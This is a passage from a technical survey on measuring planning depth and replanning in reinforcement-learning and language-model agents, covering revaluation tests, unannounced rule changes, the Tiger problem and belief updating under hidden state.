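| Stored values and three steps of lookahead | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Successor representation, reward swap | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Successor representation, transition swap | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Stored values with ample replay | Passes | Passes | Passes |
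| Full planner | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The one-way routes are essential because, in an open grid, an agent might look far enough ahead to see that T1 has lost its value but still find a plan that stops just outside the retrained zone. The stored value there still reflects the old 4 points, so the agent would walk towards the zone and stay near its edge. The back-and-forth movement of Wan and colleagues' failing planners fits this pattern.

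The two routes should also be equally long, so that discounting doesn't favour either one. Rooms that are close together shouldn't look more alike than rooms that are far apart. Otherwise, a neural network might apply the new value to nearby rooms because they look similar, and the evaluator would mistake this for short lookahead. Errors in a learned model can accumulate with distance, so the evaluator should check the agent's predictions one step at a time. For a language model, the evaluator could describe the changed reward in the prompt. No stored values nearer to the choice would then have changed, so $d$ would have to be the distance to the reward itself.

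The published LoCA results don't provide this measure. Van Seijen and colleagues started their test runs roughly midway between the two end points, and Wan and colleagues averaged over starting positions across the whole environment. Wan and colleagues note that exactly where the original test's runs start can change the LoCA regret considerably. Reporting the results separately for each distance from the changed zone would show how much of that variation comes from distance, but the evaluator could interpret the effect of distance as planning depth only if the routes were one-way.

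## How is replanning measured when the rules change without notice?

In a revaluation test, the agent practises with the changed reward before the evaluator tests its choices elsewhere. When a rule changes without notice during play, the agent gets no such practice. It has to notice that something has changed, work out the new rule, and then make a new plan. A slow recovery can come from any of these steps, but only the last is planning.

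### Three stages in one recovery curve

Suppose the agent has learned to use the yellow key in the corridor, and the evaluator then changes the rule without notice so that only the blue key works. The agent can notice the change when the yellow key fails and confirm the new rule when the blue key works. It has replanned when it heads for the blue key from the start. Recording only the success rate produces a single curve that falls and rises again, which doesn't separate these three steps.

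Goel, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *NovelGym*, a toolkit for changing crafting games, define the usual measures of this curve. If $S_{\text{pre}}$ is the success rate before the change, $S_0$ the rate immediately after it and $S_{\text{post}}$ the rate once the agent has adapted, then

$$\text{immediate drop} = S_{\text{pre}} - S_0, \qquad \text{time to adapt} = t_{\text{adapted}} - c, \qquad \text{final performance} = S_{\text{post}}.$$

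Here $c$ is the time of the change and $t_{\text{adapted}}$ is the time when the success rate meets a criterion set in advance. Measuring how well the agent notices changes requires a further signal, such as a report from the agent at time $\tau$ that the rules have changed:

$$\text{detection delay} = \tau - c \;\; (\tau \ge c), \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{\text{unchanged runs with a report}}{\text{all unchanged runs}}.$$

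Evaluators need to measure both the detection delay and the false alarm rate, because an agent that constantly reports changes has no delay. Suppose the right key fails by chance one time in ten. While the rules stay the same, an agent that reports a change after a single failure raises a false alarm on 10% of its attempts. Waiting for three failures in a row makes false alarms rarer, since three attempts all fail by chance only 0.1% of the time, but the agent then notices a real change two attempts later.

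The delay also includes time before the agent could have noticed the change. If the keys switch at the start of the ten-action solution, the agent can't find out until its seventh action, when it tries the door. So the evaluator should also report the delay from the first observation that conflicts with the old rule.

The immediate drop has a similar problem, because the new task may simply be harder. When the ice in Frozen Lake becomes more slippery, even a perfect player reaches the goal less often. Keplinger and colleagues avoid this by comparing two policies in the changed environment:

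$$\text{regret} = V_{\text{new}}^{\pi^*_{\text{new}}} - V_{\text{new}}^{\pi^*_{\text{old}}}.$$

One measure is the return of the best new policy minus the return of the policy that was best before the change. Since the best new policy is usually unknown, the toolkit also offers a substitute that compares the scores of a set of trained agents before and after the change. This substitute doesn't separate the effect of outdated behaviour from the effect of a harder task.

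Two agents can also produce the same curve for different reasons. Suppose each episode leaves time to try only one key. Agent A plans, but it usually puts a failure down to chance. After each failed episode, it concludes with a probability of 0.1 that the keys have changed, and from then on it always fetches the blue one. Agent B relies on habit, and after each episode its probability of fetching the blue key moves a tenth of the way towards 1. Averaged over many runs, both agents' success rate after $n$ episodes is

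$$1 - 0.9^n.$$

The figure is 0% at first, 65% after ten episodes and 96% after thirty. Both agents immediately drop by the same amount, take 29 episodes to pass 95%, and reach the same final performance.

In individual runs, A switches from constant failure to constant success, whereas B alternates between the two for a while. A habit can also change abruptly, so a new layout is a better test of planning than a sudden switch. If B has a separate habit for each layout, it will still fetch the yellow key there, while A will go straight for the blue one. Announcing the change also distinguishes the two agents, because A then succeeds in the first episode while B still needs 29 episodes.

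### Early tests with games

*"Superstition" in the Network* (Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019) describes how game-playing agents are misled when the effects of objects change. It reports that in a 2018 study, planning programs that modelled these effects were vulnerable to such changes. In the paper's own tests, agents played WaferThinMints, a game in which each of the first nine mints eaten earns a point, but the tenth kills the agent and loses it 20 points. A reinforcement-learning agent averaged −6.2 points, although it might have improved with more training. Six planning programs, which could simulate the true rules but had only 40 milliseconds per move, averaged between −5.2 and 8.8.

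A green bar in this game shows how full the agent is, so the switch is signalled. If the state includes the bar, the rule never changes, because the tenth mint is always fatal. Whether an agent faces a new rule or an unfamiliar state therefore depends partly on how the evaluator describes the game.

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, later funded work on such changes through a programme called SAIL-ON. One of its test games was Monopoly, in which evaluators could alter features such as the dice or the board. A changed rule is difficult to detect in Monopoly because an agent can also lose money through bad luck.

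In NovelGym, the agent builds a pogo stick in 13 steps, which include mining platinum, collecting rubber from a tree and trading with a merchant. Once an agent could do this reliably, Goel and colleagues made one change to the task. They compared two main kinds of agent. The hybrid agent follows a plan computed from written rules until an action fails, then uses reinforcement learning to reach a state from which the plan can continue. The other is a neural network that trained on the original task for four million steps and keeps training after the change. The table gives averages over ten runs, with the hybrid agent first in each cell.

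| Change | Immediate drop | Steps to adapt | Final success rate | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only an axe can break the tree | 0.69, 1.00 | 68,160, 114,240 | 1.00, 0.97 | 117, 63 |
| The merchant trades only from one cell away | 0.50, 0.94 | 96,480, 350,880 | 0.96, 0.96 | 123, 89 |
| A fence surrounds the trees | 0.41, 1.00 | 66,400, 701,760 | 0.95, 0.92 | 169, 91 |
| The crafting table is on fire | 1.00, 1.00 | 252,000, 127,200 | 0.95, 0.96 | 143, 103 |

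(The paper defines the last measure as time before the change minus time after it, but the values make sense only the other way round.)

After the fire, the retrained network adapted in half the time the hybrid agents took, although *NovelGym* states that the hybrid agents adapted faster after every change. The hybrid agents' solutions were also slower in every case, which the success rate doesn't reflect. Their adaptation times are a poor measure of replanning, because the agents spent that time learning by trial and error how to get past the obstacle, and resuming the old plan afterwards takes almost no time.

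The hybrid agent notices a change only when an action fails. In a fifth test, the researchers added a chest containing all the ingredients. No action failed, so the hybrid agent never adapted, while the retrained network found a slightly faster solution. Tests that include only harmful changes would not reveal this weakness.

### Being told that something changed, or what changed

Keplinger and colleagues' toolkit, NS-Gym, separates noticing a change from learning the new rule. A monitor detects that a quantity has changed, and a model updater corrects the transition rules that the agent plans with. The evaluator can supply either one. With basic notice, the agent is told only that something has changed, and any model it receives for planning still has the old values. With detailed notice, it can plan with a current model. Comparing performance under no notice and basic notice shows how much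 noticing the change helps, and comparing basic with detailed notice shows how much knowing the new rule helps.

In one set of experiments, the quantities changed repeatedly during an episode. The table compares average scores without notice and with detailed notice. In the pole-balancing task, the score is the number of steps survived, and in Frozen Lake, it is the share of episodes in which the agent reached the goal.

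| Agent | Pole, silent | Pole, informed | Frozen Lake, silent | Frozen Lake, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search with random play as the evaluation | 149 | 703 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Tree search combined with a trained policy | 109 | 1,392 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| AlphaZero | 251 | 204 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| DDQN, a trained policy without search | 96 | 101 | 0.27 | 0.10 |

The plain tree search is the clearest case because it has no training that could be out of date. It balanced the pole almost five times as long when its model had the current weight, so its poor result without notice came from outdated rules, not shallow search. DDQN doesn't search, so it couldn't use a current model that way. Keplinger and colleagues instead gave it some extra training in that model, which barely helped with the pole.

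The paper concludes that notice generally improves performance, but its results are more mixed. AlphaZero balanced the pole for less time when it was told about the change. Its search used the new weight, but its network had trained with the old one, and this mismatch may have misled the agent. A low score after an announced change therefore doesn't prove that the agent can't search far enough ahead.

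### Language models and hidden changes

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models notice an unannounced rule change and work out the new rule. In one scenario, the agent schedules factory orders. It sees eight quantities, such as the remaining labour hours and the trend in a production line's output, and chooses one of four interventions. A hidden rule based on three of the quantities determines the best choice. The agent makes 96 choices in 12 batches and can test cases of its own before each batch. After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, a new quantity replaces one of the three, and the effect of one of the other two reverses.

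The benchmark has 256 such runs. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and the best choices score 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash led with 67.3, followed by GPT-6 Sol with 61.9. The six models that had clearly learned something before the change dropped by an average of 26.9 points in the next batch. In the last two batches, they were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level.

The researchers also asked each agent which quantities mattered, and in which direction, just before the change and at the end of the run. In 36% of runs, the two answers were identical. Agents recognised 34% of the replacements but only 11% of the reversals. In one scheduling run, GPT-6 Sol identified the new quantity but kept the old direction for the output trend, although it had just tested two cases that differed only in that trend and so had the evidence it needed to revise its rule.

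Repeating an old test is the most direct way to detect a silent change, because the same case now gives a different result. Each of the stronger models tended to recognize the change better in runs where it repeated more tests. The benchmark doesn't measure detection delay, because it checks the model's knowledge of the rule only once after the change. It can't measure false alarms either, because runs without a change include only the final questionnaire.

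Seven models also played runs in which the rule stayed the same, and they scored 5.3 points higher on average in those runs. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 14.7 points higher. GPT-6 Sol scored only 0.6 points higher, but it tested 99 different cases per run when the rule changed and 57 when it didn't. It may have made up for the change by exploring more, in which case its average score doesn't show the full effect of the change. These results don't measure planning depth, because every choice is rewarded immediately and an agent that knew the rule could score 100 without considering anything beyond the current choice.

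*AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests replanning by giving language models 307 household tasks with hidden constraints. When the task is to remove wrinkles from a suit, for example, the house may have no iron, or the user may dislike tools that get very hot. The agent proposes a plan in words. If the plan violates any constraints, a simulated user names them and the agent tries again, so the agent has almost nothing to detect itself. The constraints are fixed from the start, and only the agent's knowledge of them changes.

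At the middle difficulty, with about 41 constraints per task, GPT-5 was the most accurate of ten models, at 67.75%. To count as correct, a plan had to satisfy every constraint and also score well for feasibility, physical plausibility, effectiveness and safety. Gemini 3.1 Pro satisfied all the constraints in 91% of tasks but was only 35% accurate, so most of its failures were poor plans that broke no constraint. Language models judged the plans, and nobody carried them out.

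Forgetting explains only some of the failures. When Liu and colleagues repeated all the disclosed constraints at every turn, more plans satisfied them, but accuracy rose by less than 3 points for three of the four models tested. In another experiment, the models received feedback on the weaknesses of a failed plan, and they often fixed one part of the plan by breaking another. Accuracy rose by about 10 points, but the share of plans that satisfied every constraint fell by roughly 20 points for two closed models and 40 for two open ones.

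These failures could still reflect task difficulty, because each constraint can rule out a good solution. To check this, an evaluator could give a fresh copy of the model all the disclosed constraints at once. If the fresh copy succeeds where the original failed, the original had trouble revising its plan. If both fail, the constrained task may be too hard for the model.

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) combines all three stages in one game. The agent sees a five-by-five window of a larger grid and has to collect three key fragments and leave through a door. Special tiles follow a hidden rule. If the agent has plenty of energy, a tile yields a fragment half the time, but if its energy is low and a hazard is nearby, the tile becomes another hazard. Every 25 steps, the "weather" can change how reliable actions are and how much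 energy they use. Every 50 steps, the agent may be moved to another cell, and every 100 steps, its movement and sensors can get worse.

Five models played 50 games on each of three grid sizes. The best success rates were 50% on the six-by-six grid, 42% on eight-by-eight and 38% on ten-by-ten. The prompt warned that the environment could shift and the event log marked some shifts, so the models had some notice of the changes. The decline in the agent's own abilities probably had little effect on the wins, because the four stronger models' successful games lasted 23 to 85 steps on average and most ended before step 100.

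The researchers also varied some disturbances one at a time. GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when it was moved every ten steps, perhaps because the moves helped it explore. Each of these results comes from only five games, and the researchers didn't test the weather or the declining abilities separately. The success rates therefore show that the combination is difficult, but not how much of the difficulty comes from replanning.

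### Controls that isolate replanning

An evaluator can separate the three stages by making the same rule change silently, with an announcement only that a rule has changed, and with a statement of the new rule. The last condition applies the rule-disclosure comparison to a rule that changes. The table gives invented adaptation times, in episodes, for three agents that recover equally fast from a silent change.

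| Invented agent | Silent | Change announced | New rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to notice | 30 | 4 | 1 |
| Slow to work out the rule | 30 | 28 | 1 |
| Slow to replan | 30 | 30 | 28 |

The difference between the first two columns estimates the time spent noticing the rule change, and the difference between the last two estimates the time spent working out the new rule. The last column estimates the time spent replanning. These estimates assume that the agent understands the messages and that the stages don't overlap. An agent that considers several possible rules from the start may notice the change and identify the new rule in the same step.

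To test whether earlier experience helps, the evaluator trains an identical agent from scratch on the new rules. If the third agent in the table needs 28 episodes and the fresh agent also needs 28, the earlier training didn't help. If the fresh agent needs only 15, the earlier training is slowing the third agent down.

Different studies have used different controls:

- **Announcing the change:** NS-Gym offers this as basic notice. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka gave every agent a general warning, so their results don't show what the warning was worth.
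- **Stating the new rule:** NS-Gym does this with a current model, and AdaPlanBench by naming each violated constraint.
- **Starting fresh:** van Seijen and colleagues trained their agents from scratch on the changed task.
- **Leaving the rule unchanged:** AdaExploreBench uses this to estimate the total cost of a change.

To measure how far ahead an agent replans, the evaluator also has to vary the distance between the current decision and the consequences of the new rule. NovelGym nearly does this, since the fence blocks the eighth step of the plan and the merchant's new rule affects the tenth. But these are also different types of changes, so distance isn't the only possible reason for different results.

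The corridor with one key allows a cleaner test. Suppose the door at first takes two actions to open. The goal is then 11 actions away and the limit is ten, so the agent learns to take the coin. The evaluator then tells the agent that the door now opens in one action, which brings the goal within the limit. An agent that looks all ten steps ahead should turn left for the key, while one that looks less far ahead should still take the coin. In the shorter version, with the key at the start and a limit of six actions, an agent needs to look only six steps ahead to respond to the same change. An agent that switches in the short version but not in the long one has a decision depth of at least six but less than ten.

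A language model might turn left only because the message mentions the door. The evaluator can test for this by reducing the opening time from three actions to two. The message barely changes, but the goal remains out of reach, so an agent that plans should still take the coin.

### Gradual change

When a rule changes gradually, there is no single moment from which to count the delay in replanning. In one NS-Gym experiment, the agent walks beside a cliff and at first always moves in its intended direction. After each of its first ten decisions, the probability of doing so falls by 0.02. Suppose the short route along the edge is best only while this probability is at least 0.9. That route then stops being best after the sixth decision. Counted from then, an agent that switches to a safer route after the eighth decision is two decisions late.

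More generally, the evaluator can start counting when keeping the old policy begins to cost more than a chosen amount $\varepsilon$:

$$c_\varepsilon = \min\{t : V_t^{*} - V_t^{\pi_{\text{old}}} > \varepsilon\}.$$

Here $V_t^{*}$ is the value of the best policy for an agent that knows how the rules will keep changing. Future changes matter because a route takes several steps. An agent that leaves the edge after the fourth decision may have raised a false alarm, or it may have noticed the trend and predicted that the route would soon become dangerous.

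The immediate drop in performance after a rule change is uninformative, since performance may never fall suddenly. An agent that adapts well can produce the same flat performance curve as an agent unaffected by the change. To tell them apart, the evaluator can run a copy of the agent that isn't allowed to adapt. If the copy's performance declines while the original's stays level, the original is adapting.

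Announcing changes is also much less useful when a quantity changes at every step, because a flag that reports a change is always on and can't help the agent decide when to replan. Even the current value soon goes out of date. In the pole-balancing experiment, the pole's mass starts at 0.1 and rises by 0.1 after each decision, so it reaches 1.1 after ten decisions. A search that assumes the current mass becomes less accurate with each step it looks ahead, and NS-Gym never reveals future values.

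When the rules change without notice, a short lookahead may be sensible for the same reason as with a poorly learned model. An evaluator can compare the agent with two reference planners that have the same search budget, one that assumes the current rules will last and another that knows the schedule of changes. When the two planners choose differently, an agent that makes the second planner's choice is probably predicting how the rules will change as well as planning with them.

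## How is planning measured when part of the state is hidden?

An agent can know every rule of a game and still not know which state it is in, like a card player who can't see the opponent's hand. It has to act on its belief about the state, which it can often improve by gathering information, for example by using a turn to look behind a door. The agent gives something up now and benefits only later, when it makes a better choice, so gathering information can be a sign of planning. But an agent may also gather information out of habit, because its designers reward it for doing so, or because every other action looks worse.

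### Updating a belief

After taking action $a$ and observing $o$, an agent with belief $b$ should revise its probability for each state $s'$ by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s') = \frac{P(o \mid s', a)\,\sum_s P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{P(o \mid b, a)}.$$

The sum predicts the new state from the old belief and the transition rules. The factor before it is the probability of the observation given that state, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

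The Tiger problem is a standard small example. A tiger is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. Listening loses 1 point and gives a signal that identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, opening the tiger's door loses 100, and opening either door ends the game. The tiger never moves, so only the signals change the agent's belief about where it is. After two signals from the left, the probability that the tiger is on the left is $0.85^2/(0.85^2 + 0.15^2)$, or about 0.97. Each signal from the right cancels one from the left.

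| Lead of one side in signals | Probability that the tiger is there | Expected points from opening the other door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 9.4 |

An agent updates its belief using only what it has already observed. To plan, it also has to predict how that belief would change after observations it hasn't made yet. An agent can be good at updating its belief but unable to make these predictions.

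### Why listening proves little

A myopic agent also listens, even though it considers only the immediate reward and not how a signal could improve later choices. At the start, the expected reward is −1 for listening and −45 for opening a door, so it listens. After one signal, opening a door still has an expected reward of −6.5, so it listens again. Once one side leads by two signals, the expected reward for opening rises to 6.7, and it opens. It listens 2.7 times on average and earns about 4 points per game.

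Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, ran several planners on this version. These are hand-built search programs, not learned agents, and they are given the rules and update their beliefs exactly. A planner that searched six steps ahead listened 4.3 times on average and earned 5.2 points. Another, which searched one step ahead and assumed it would have to open a door after the next signal, listened once, opened a door, and lost 8 points on average. The number of listens doesn't rise steadily with search depth, since the myopic agent listens more often than the one-step program.

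Listening a third time after two agreeing signals is better evidence of how far ahead an agent plans. If planners assign zero value to the positions where their lookahead stops, a two-step planner opens the door after the two signals, while a three-step planner listens again. But the two-step planner values opening at 6.68 and listening at 6.62, so a tiny error in its estimates would reverse its choice.

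### Adding a way out

A small change to the game makes the agent's first listen informative about its planning. Suppose the agent has at most three actions and can also leave, which scores 0 points and ends the game. Listening is then no longer the action that loses the fewest points.

- **One step of lookahead:** opening is worth −45, listening −1 and leaving 0, so the agent leaves.
- **Two steps:** after one signal, opening is worth −6.5, so the best second action is to leave. Listening first would cost 1 point for nothing, and the agent leaves at once.
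- **Three steps:** the agent can listen twice, open a door if the signals agree and leave if they don't.

The two signals are both right with probability $0.85^2 = 0.7225$ and both wrong with probability $0.15^2 = 0.0225$. They disagree in the remaining 25.5% of games, in which the agent leaves. The plan is therefore worth

$$0.7225 \times 10 \;-\; 0.0225 \times 100 \;-\; 2 \;=\; 2.975.$$

This is better than leaving, so the three-step planner listens. In this version, listening shows that the agent looks at least three steps ahead, unless it has learned a habit of listening or gets a bonus for it. A learned value function could also lead the agent to listen with less planning, because an agent that already assigns a belief of 0.85 its true value of 3.975 needs to look only one step ahead.

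The agent must also know how reliable the signals are. If it believes they are right more than about 92% of the time, a single signal seems enough to justify opening a door, and a two-step planner will listen. The evaluator should state the signals' accuracy and check that the agent can work out the belief after one signal.

Raising the penalty for opening the tiger's door increases the required depth, because the agent needs more agreeing signals before opening a door is worth the risk. The other rules stay the same. The table assumes that the action limit equals the required depth.

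| Penalty | Agreeing signals before opening | Required depth | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 3 | 2.975 |
| 300 | 3 | 4 | 2.384 |
| 1,500 | 4 | 5 | 1.098 |

An agent that listens when the penalty is 100 but leaves when it is 300 behaves like a three-step planner, but it may just be avoiding large losses. An evaluator can check this by including a game with a penalty of 300 and one perfectly reliable signal. An agent that also leaves that game is reacting to the size of the penalty.

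### When a bonus looks like foresight

Designers often reward an agent directly for reducing its uncertainty. Cooper and Velasquez measure the expected reduction by

$$I(b) = H(b) - \mathbb{E}_o\big[H(b'_o)\big],$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the belief, which is highest when all states are equally likely, and $b'_o$ is the belief after observation $o$. The first listen in Tiger reduces entropy by 0.27. If the bonus has a weight of 1, it doesn't cover the cost of listening. With a weight of 20, which Cooper and Velasquez selected for Tiger by trial, it is worth 5.4 points, so even a one-step agent would listen in the version with a way out. In the standard version, their one-step agent with this bonus earned 5.3 points, about as much as the six-step planner without one.

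Another comparison used two planners with the same search depth, one with a bonus of weight 1 and one that used only reward. Besides Tiger, it included a diagnosis task, in which the agent loses some reward for each test it runs to distinguish four conditions, and a bandit task, in which it loses some reward for each of four options it inspects before choosing one. The table shows how many percentage points higher the success rate was with the bonus, at four discount factors.

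| Task | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| Diagnosis | −1.6 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| Bandit | −4.8 | −3.0 | 22.0 | 16.2 |

Each planner played 500 games per setting, so differences of a few points could be chance. In Tiger, there is no real gap at any discount factor, because the agent has only one way to gather information. In the other two tasks, the agent also has to choose what to test, and gaps of 7 and 22 points appear once the discount factor reaches 0.99.

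Cooper and Velasquez attribute the change to heavier discounting, which they say makes the planning horizon too short for the necessary tests. But a discount factor of 0.95 corresponds to a horizon of 20 steps, and these planners searched only two or three steps ahead in the two tasks. A simpler explanation is that heavier discounting makes delayed rewards worth less. Waiting one step for a reward of 10 reduces its value by 0.5 points at 0.95, which is as much as an inspection deducts in the bandit task, but by only 0.1 at 0.99.

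Both planners searched equally far, so search depth doesn't explain any of these gaps. In the bandit task without discounting, the planner with the bonus made 5.2 inspections per game and the other made 3.5. An evaluator who treated inspections as a sign of foresight would wrongly conclude that the planner with the bonus plans further ahead.

The effect is even larger in a search for a target hidden in a grid of 64 cells. Each scan deducts 1 point, splits the grid in half and indicates the correct half 80% of the time. Collecting from the right cell earns 10 points, and collecting from a wrong cell loses 50. Three different scans raise the expected score from collecting by 2.9 points but deduct 3, while four raise it by 5.2 and deduct 4. A planner therefore has to look at least four scans ahead to find a net gain from scanning. At a search depth of two, the planner found the target in 2.5%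 of games without the bonus and 66.5% with it. In an earlier set of runs at the same depth, the planner without the bonus never scanned.

Gathering information is also evidence of planning only if it takes actions the agent would not otherwise need. In another of their tasks, the agent looks for a hidden goal and receives a "warm" or "cold" signal after every move. On all three grid sizes, an agent that always moved towards the cell most likely to contain the goal did better than one that planned its moves to gain information. It learned what it needed on the way, so its success is little evidence of lookahead.

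### Acting against a stated belief

An agent that stops gathering information too early may think it already knows the answer, or it may recognise its uncertainty and guess anyway. Asking the agent for its belief before each action helps distinguish these cases. Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* with three small open models that take images as input. Before each action, the model wrote a line listing the answers it still considered possible. In one task, the model lifted cups to find a red cylinder. After two lifts without success, a correct line would list cups 2 and 4.

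They used three sets of tasks:

- **HiddenGames:** seven tasks, including Minesweeper, a search for a key in MiniGrid, and versions of Frozen Lake and Sokoban with a hidden goal or target. Three take place on a simulated table, including the one with the cups.
- **Pro-Worlds:** 15 picture puzzles in which the agent moves a small window over a larger image, up to 35 times, and then chooses one of eight or ten answers.
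- **RoboQuest:** ten robot tasks in simulated kitchens, such as finding the odd parcel by weighing.

In the first two sets, the simulator contains every possible hidden answer and what each action would reveal, so it can compute the exact belief that the evidence supports. Sin and colleagues compared the model's written line with this belief, and counted the evidence as sufficient once the most likely answer had a probability of at least 0.95. For RoboQuest, which has no exact belief, they used language models to judge the written lines, and counted the evidence as sufficient when the agent had met all the task's requirements for gathering it. The RoboQuest figures are therefore less certain.

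The prompt told the models to answer only when the evidence identified the answer. In turns where the evidence was insufficient and the model itself still listed several possible answers, it answered immediately 3% to 68% of the time, depending on the model and the set of tasks. Sin and colleagues then trained the models with rewards that were based on the exact belief and penalised premature answers, even correct ones. After training, the models answered immediately in 0.1% to 2.2% of such turns.

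The version of Tiger in which the agent can leave shows how to separate a poor belief from poor use of a belief. Suppose the agent has heard two signals from the left and has one action remaining. It should open the right-hand door if it is more than 91% sure that the tiger is on the left, and otherwise leave. The correct belief after those two signals is 97%, so it should open the door.

| Stated belief | Action | Interpretation |
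|---|---|---|
| 97% | Opens the right-hand door | Good belief, used well |
| 70% | Leaves | Poor belief, used well |
| 97% | Leaves | Good belief, used poorly |
| 70% | Opens the right-hand door | Poor belief, used poorly |

The agent in the last row makes the same move as the agent in the first, so neither of its mistakes would show up in its score. To find them, the evaluator has to compare the stated belief with the evidence and then compare the action with the stated belief.

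Both kinds of failure occurred in Sin and colleagues' study. Before training, the line listed exactly the answers that were still possible in about 47% of turns in HiddenGames and 76% to 82% in Pro-Worlds. Training didn't consistently make the lines more accurate, and each new observation added about as much evidence as it had before training. The models improved mainly because they stopped answering while their lines still listed several possibilities. In HiddenGames, the share of runs in which they answered with sufficient evidence rose from 8% to 51%, but only 66% of those answers were correct. When a trained model answered wrongly in the table tasks despite sufficient evidence, its line had excluded the true answer in at least 85% of cases, so the remaining errors came mostly from poor beliefs.

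The line a model writes may not reflect the belief that guides its action. Training adjusted the line and the action together, so the model may have learned to list several answers whenever it was about to continue. An evaluator could test this by editing the line before the model chooses its action. If the model answers when the line lists one cup and continues when it lists two, the line influences the choice.

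The mismatch is also weak evidence about deep planning. With two cups left, an immediate answer is right half the time, whereas lifting one more cup takes little time and makes the next answer certain. A planner needs to look only two steps ahead to see this. Choosing what to look at can require looking further ahead, but only in some of the tasks. Sin and colleagues ran a reference planner with the exact belief and compared its choices with random steps, using the same rule for when to answer.

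| Task | Games solved with planned steps | Games solved with random steps |
|---|---|---|
| Minesweeper | 83.0% | 10.7% |
| Key search in MiniGrid | 100% | 49.0% |
| Frozen Lake | 100% | 26.8% |
| Sokoban | 98.4% | 24.2% |
| Table tasks | 100% | 100% |

Within HiddenGames, the trained models improved most in the table tasks, where random steps work as well as chosen ones. They didn't improve in Minesweeper or the key search, where the choice of step matters a lot. The training evidently taught them when to stop gathering evidence but not how to plan a search for it.

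### Showing the agent the hidden state

In an observability comparison, the evaluator runs the same agent on the same task with the state hidden and with the state visible. This resembles the rule-disclosure comparison, but the evaluator reveals the current state instead of the rules. If the agent succeeds only when it can see the state, hidden information caused the failure. The agent may have forgotten an observation, misread it, updated its belief wrongly or failed to plan for uncertainty.

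Revealing the state can also change how far ahead an agent must plan. In the Tiger problem, an agent that can see the tiger needs one step of lookahead to open the safe door. When the tiger is hidden and the agent has the option to leave, it needs three. An agent that can look only two steps ahead would succeed in the first version and leave in the second, even with perfect memory and belief updates. The evaluator might then mistake a planning failure for a memory failure.

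Lefebvre and Durand's results in random environments suggest that hiding the state can also reduce the required planning depth. Planning horizons were shorter when the state was hidden, and planning with too short a horizon reduced the average score less. An agent with short lookahead could therefore come closer to the best possible score when it sees less. However, those agents had no memory, so the results don't isolate the effect of hidden information.

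The evaluator can separate these causes by revealing information in stages. In Tiger, there would be four conditions:

| What the agent receives | What it still has to do |
|---|---|
| The tiger's location | Choose a door |
| The exact current belief | Plan under uncertainty |
| A list of all signals so far | Update its belief and plan |
| Only the latest signal | Remember, update its belief and plan |

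The last three conditions require the same planning depth, because a perfect player could work out the same belief in each. A drop in performance from the third condition to the fourth suggests a problem with memory, and a drop from the second to the third suggests a problem with belief updating. If the agent still leaves in the second condition, it probably can't plan far enough ahead, and the evaluator can vary the penalty to find the level at which it stops listening. The first condition requires a different depth, so it is useful only for checking that the agent understands the doors and the controls.

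Perception needs a separate control. For example, the evaluator could give the signals once as text and once as sounds or pictures, with everything else unchanged. Sin and colleagues gave their models the full history of actions and observations at every turn, so missing history can't explain the premature answers. But the models still had to read the images, and misreading them may explain many of the false beliefs.

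Tiger is small enough to solve by hand, but finding the best plan with a hidden state soon becomes infeasible in larger tasks. The staged comparison is still possible if the simulator can compute the exact belief, because the evaluator can show it to the agent without knowing the best action. In ForageWorld, where decoders predicted a forager's later position, an evaluator could show the agent the parts of the map it has already visited. The agent would then not have to remember them, and it would learn nothing new. Showing the whole map would also let the agent plan routes to places it had never seen, so better performance could come from either the reduced memory demand or the new information.

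## Which measurements can still be computed?

To judge whether an agent chose badly, an evaluator has to know what a good choice would have been. This usually requires a reference planner, a program whose knowledge and computing limits are stated. When an exact planner, which always finds the best choice, would take too much computation, evaluators need a reference planner that takes less, or a measure that works without one.

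### How quickly the possibilities multiply

An agent that chooses among 4 actions at each of 10 steps has about a million possible action sequences. If each action can produce either of two observations, the agent can react to what it sees, so the planner has to consider all of the roughly one billion combined histories of actions and observations. If any of five rule sets may also apply at each step, there are 9.8 million possible rule sequences, each of which can occur with any of those histories.

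| What can vary | Number of cases | Time at a billion cases per second |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | $4^{10} \approx 1.05$ million | 0.001 seconds |
| Actions and observations | $(4 \times 2)^{10} \approx 1.07$ billion | 1 second |
| Actions, observations and rules | $(4 \times 2 \times 5)^{10} \approx 10^{16}$ | 121 days |

A planner can often avoid listing every sequence of actions. When the state is visible, sequences that lead to the same state have the same future, so the planner can work backwards from the last step and evaluate each state once per step. The corridor with the key and the coin allows about 60 million sequences of ten actions, but it has at most 64 combinations of position, key, door and coin. Over ten steps, the planner therefore has to evaluate at most 3,840 pairs of state and action.

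A belief can merge rule sequences in a similar way. If the next rule set depends only on the current one and the board is visible, the planner needs only five probabilities, one for each rule set that may apply now. It does not need to track earlier rule changes, which removes the factor of 9.8 million. The billion histories are harder to reduce because different histories usually lead to different beliefs.

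### What is known to be hard

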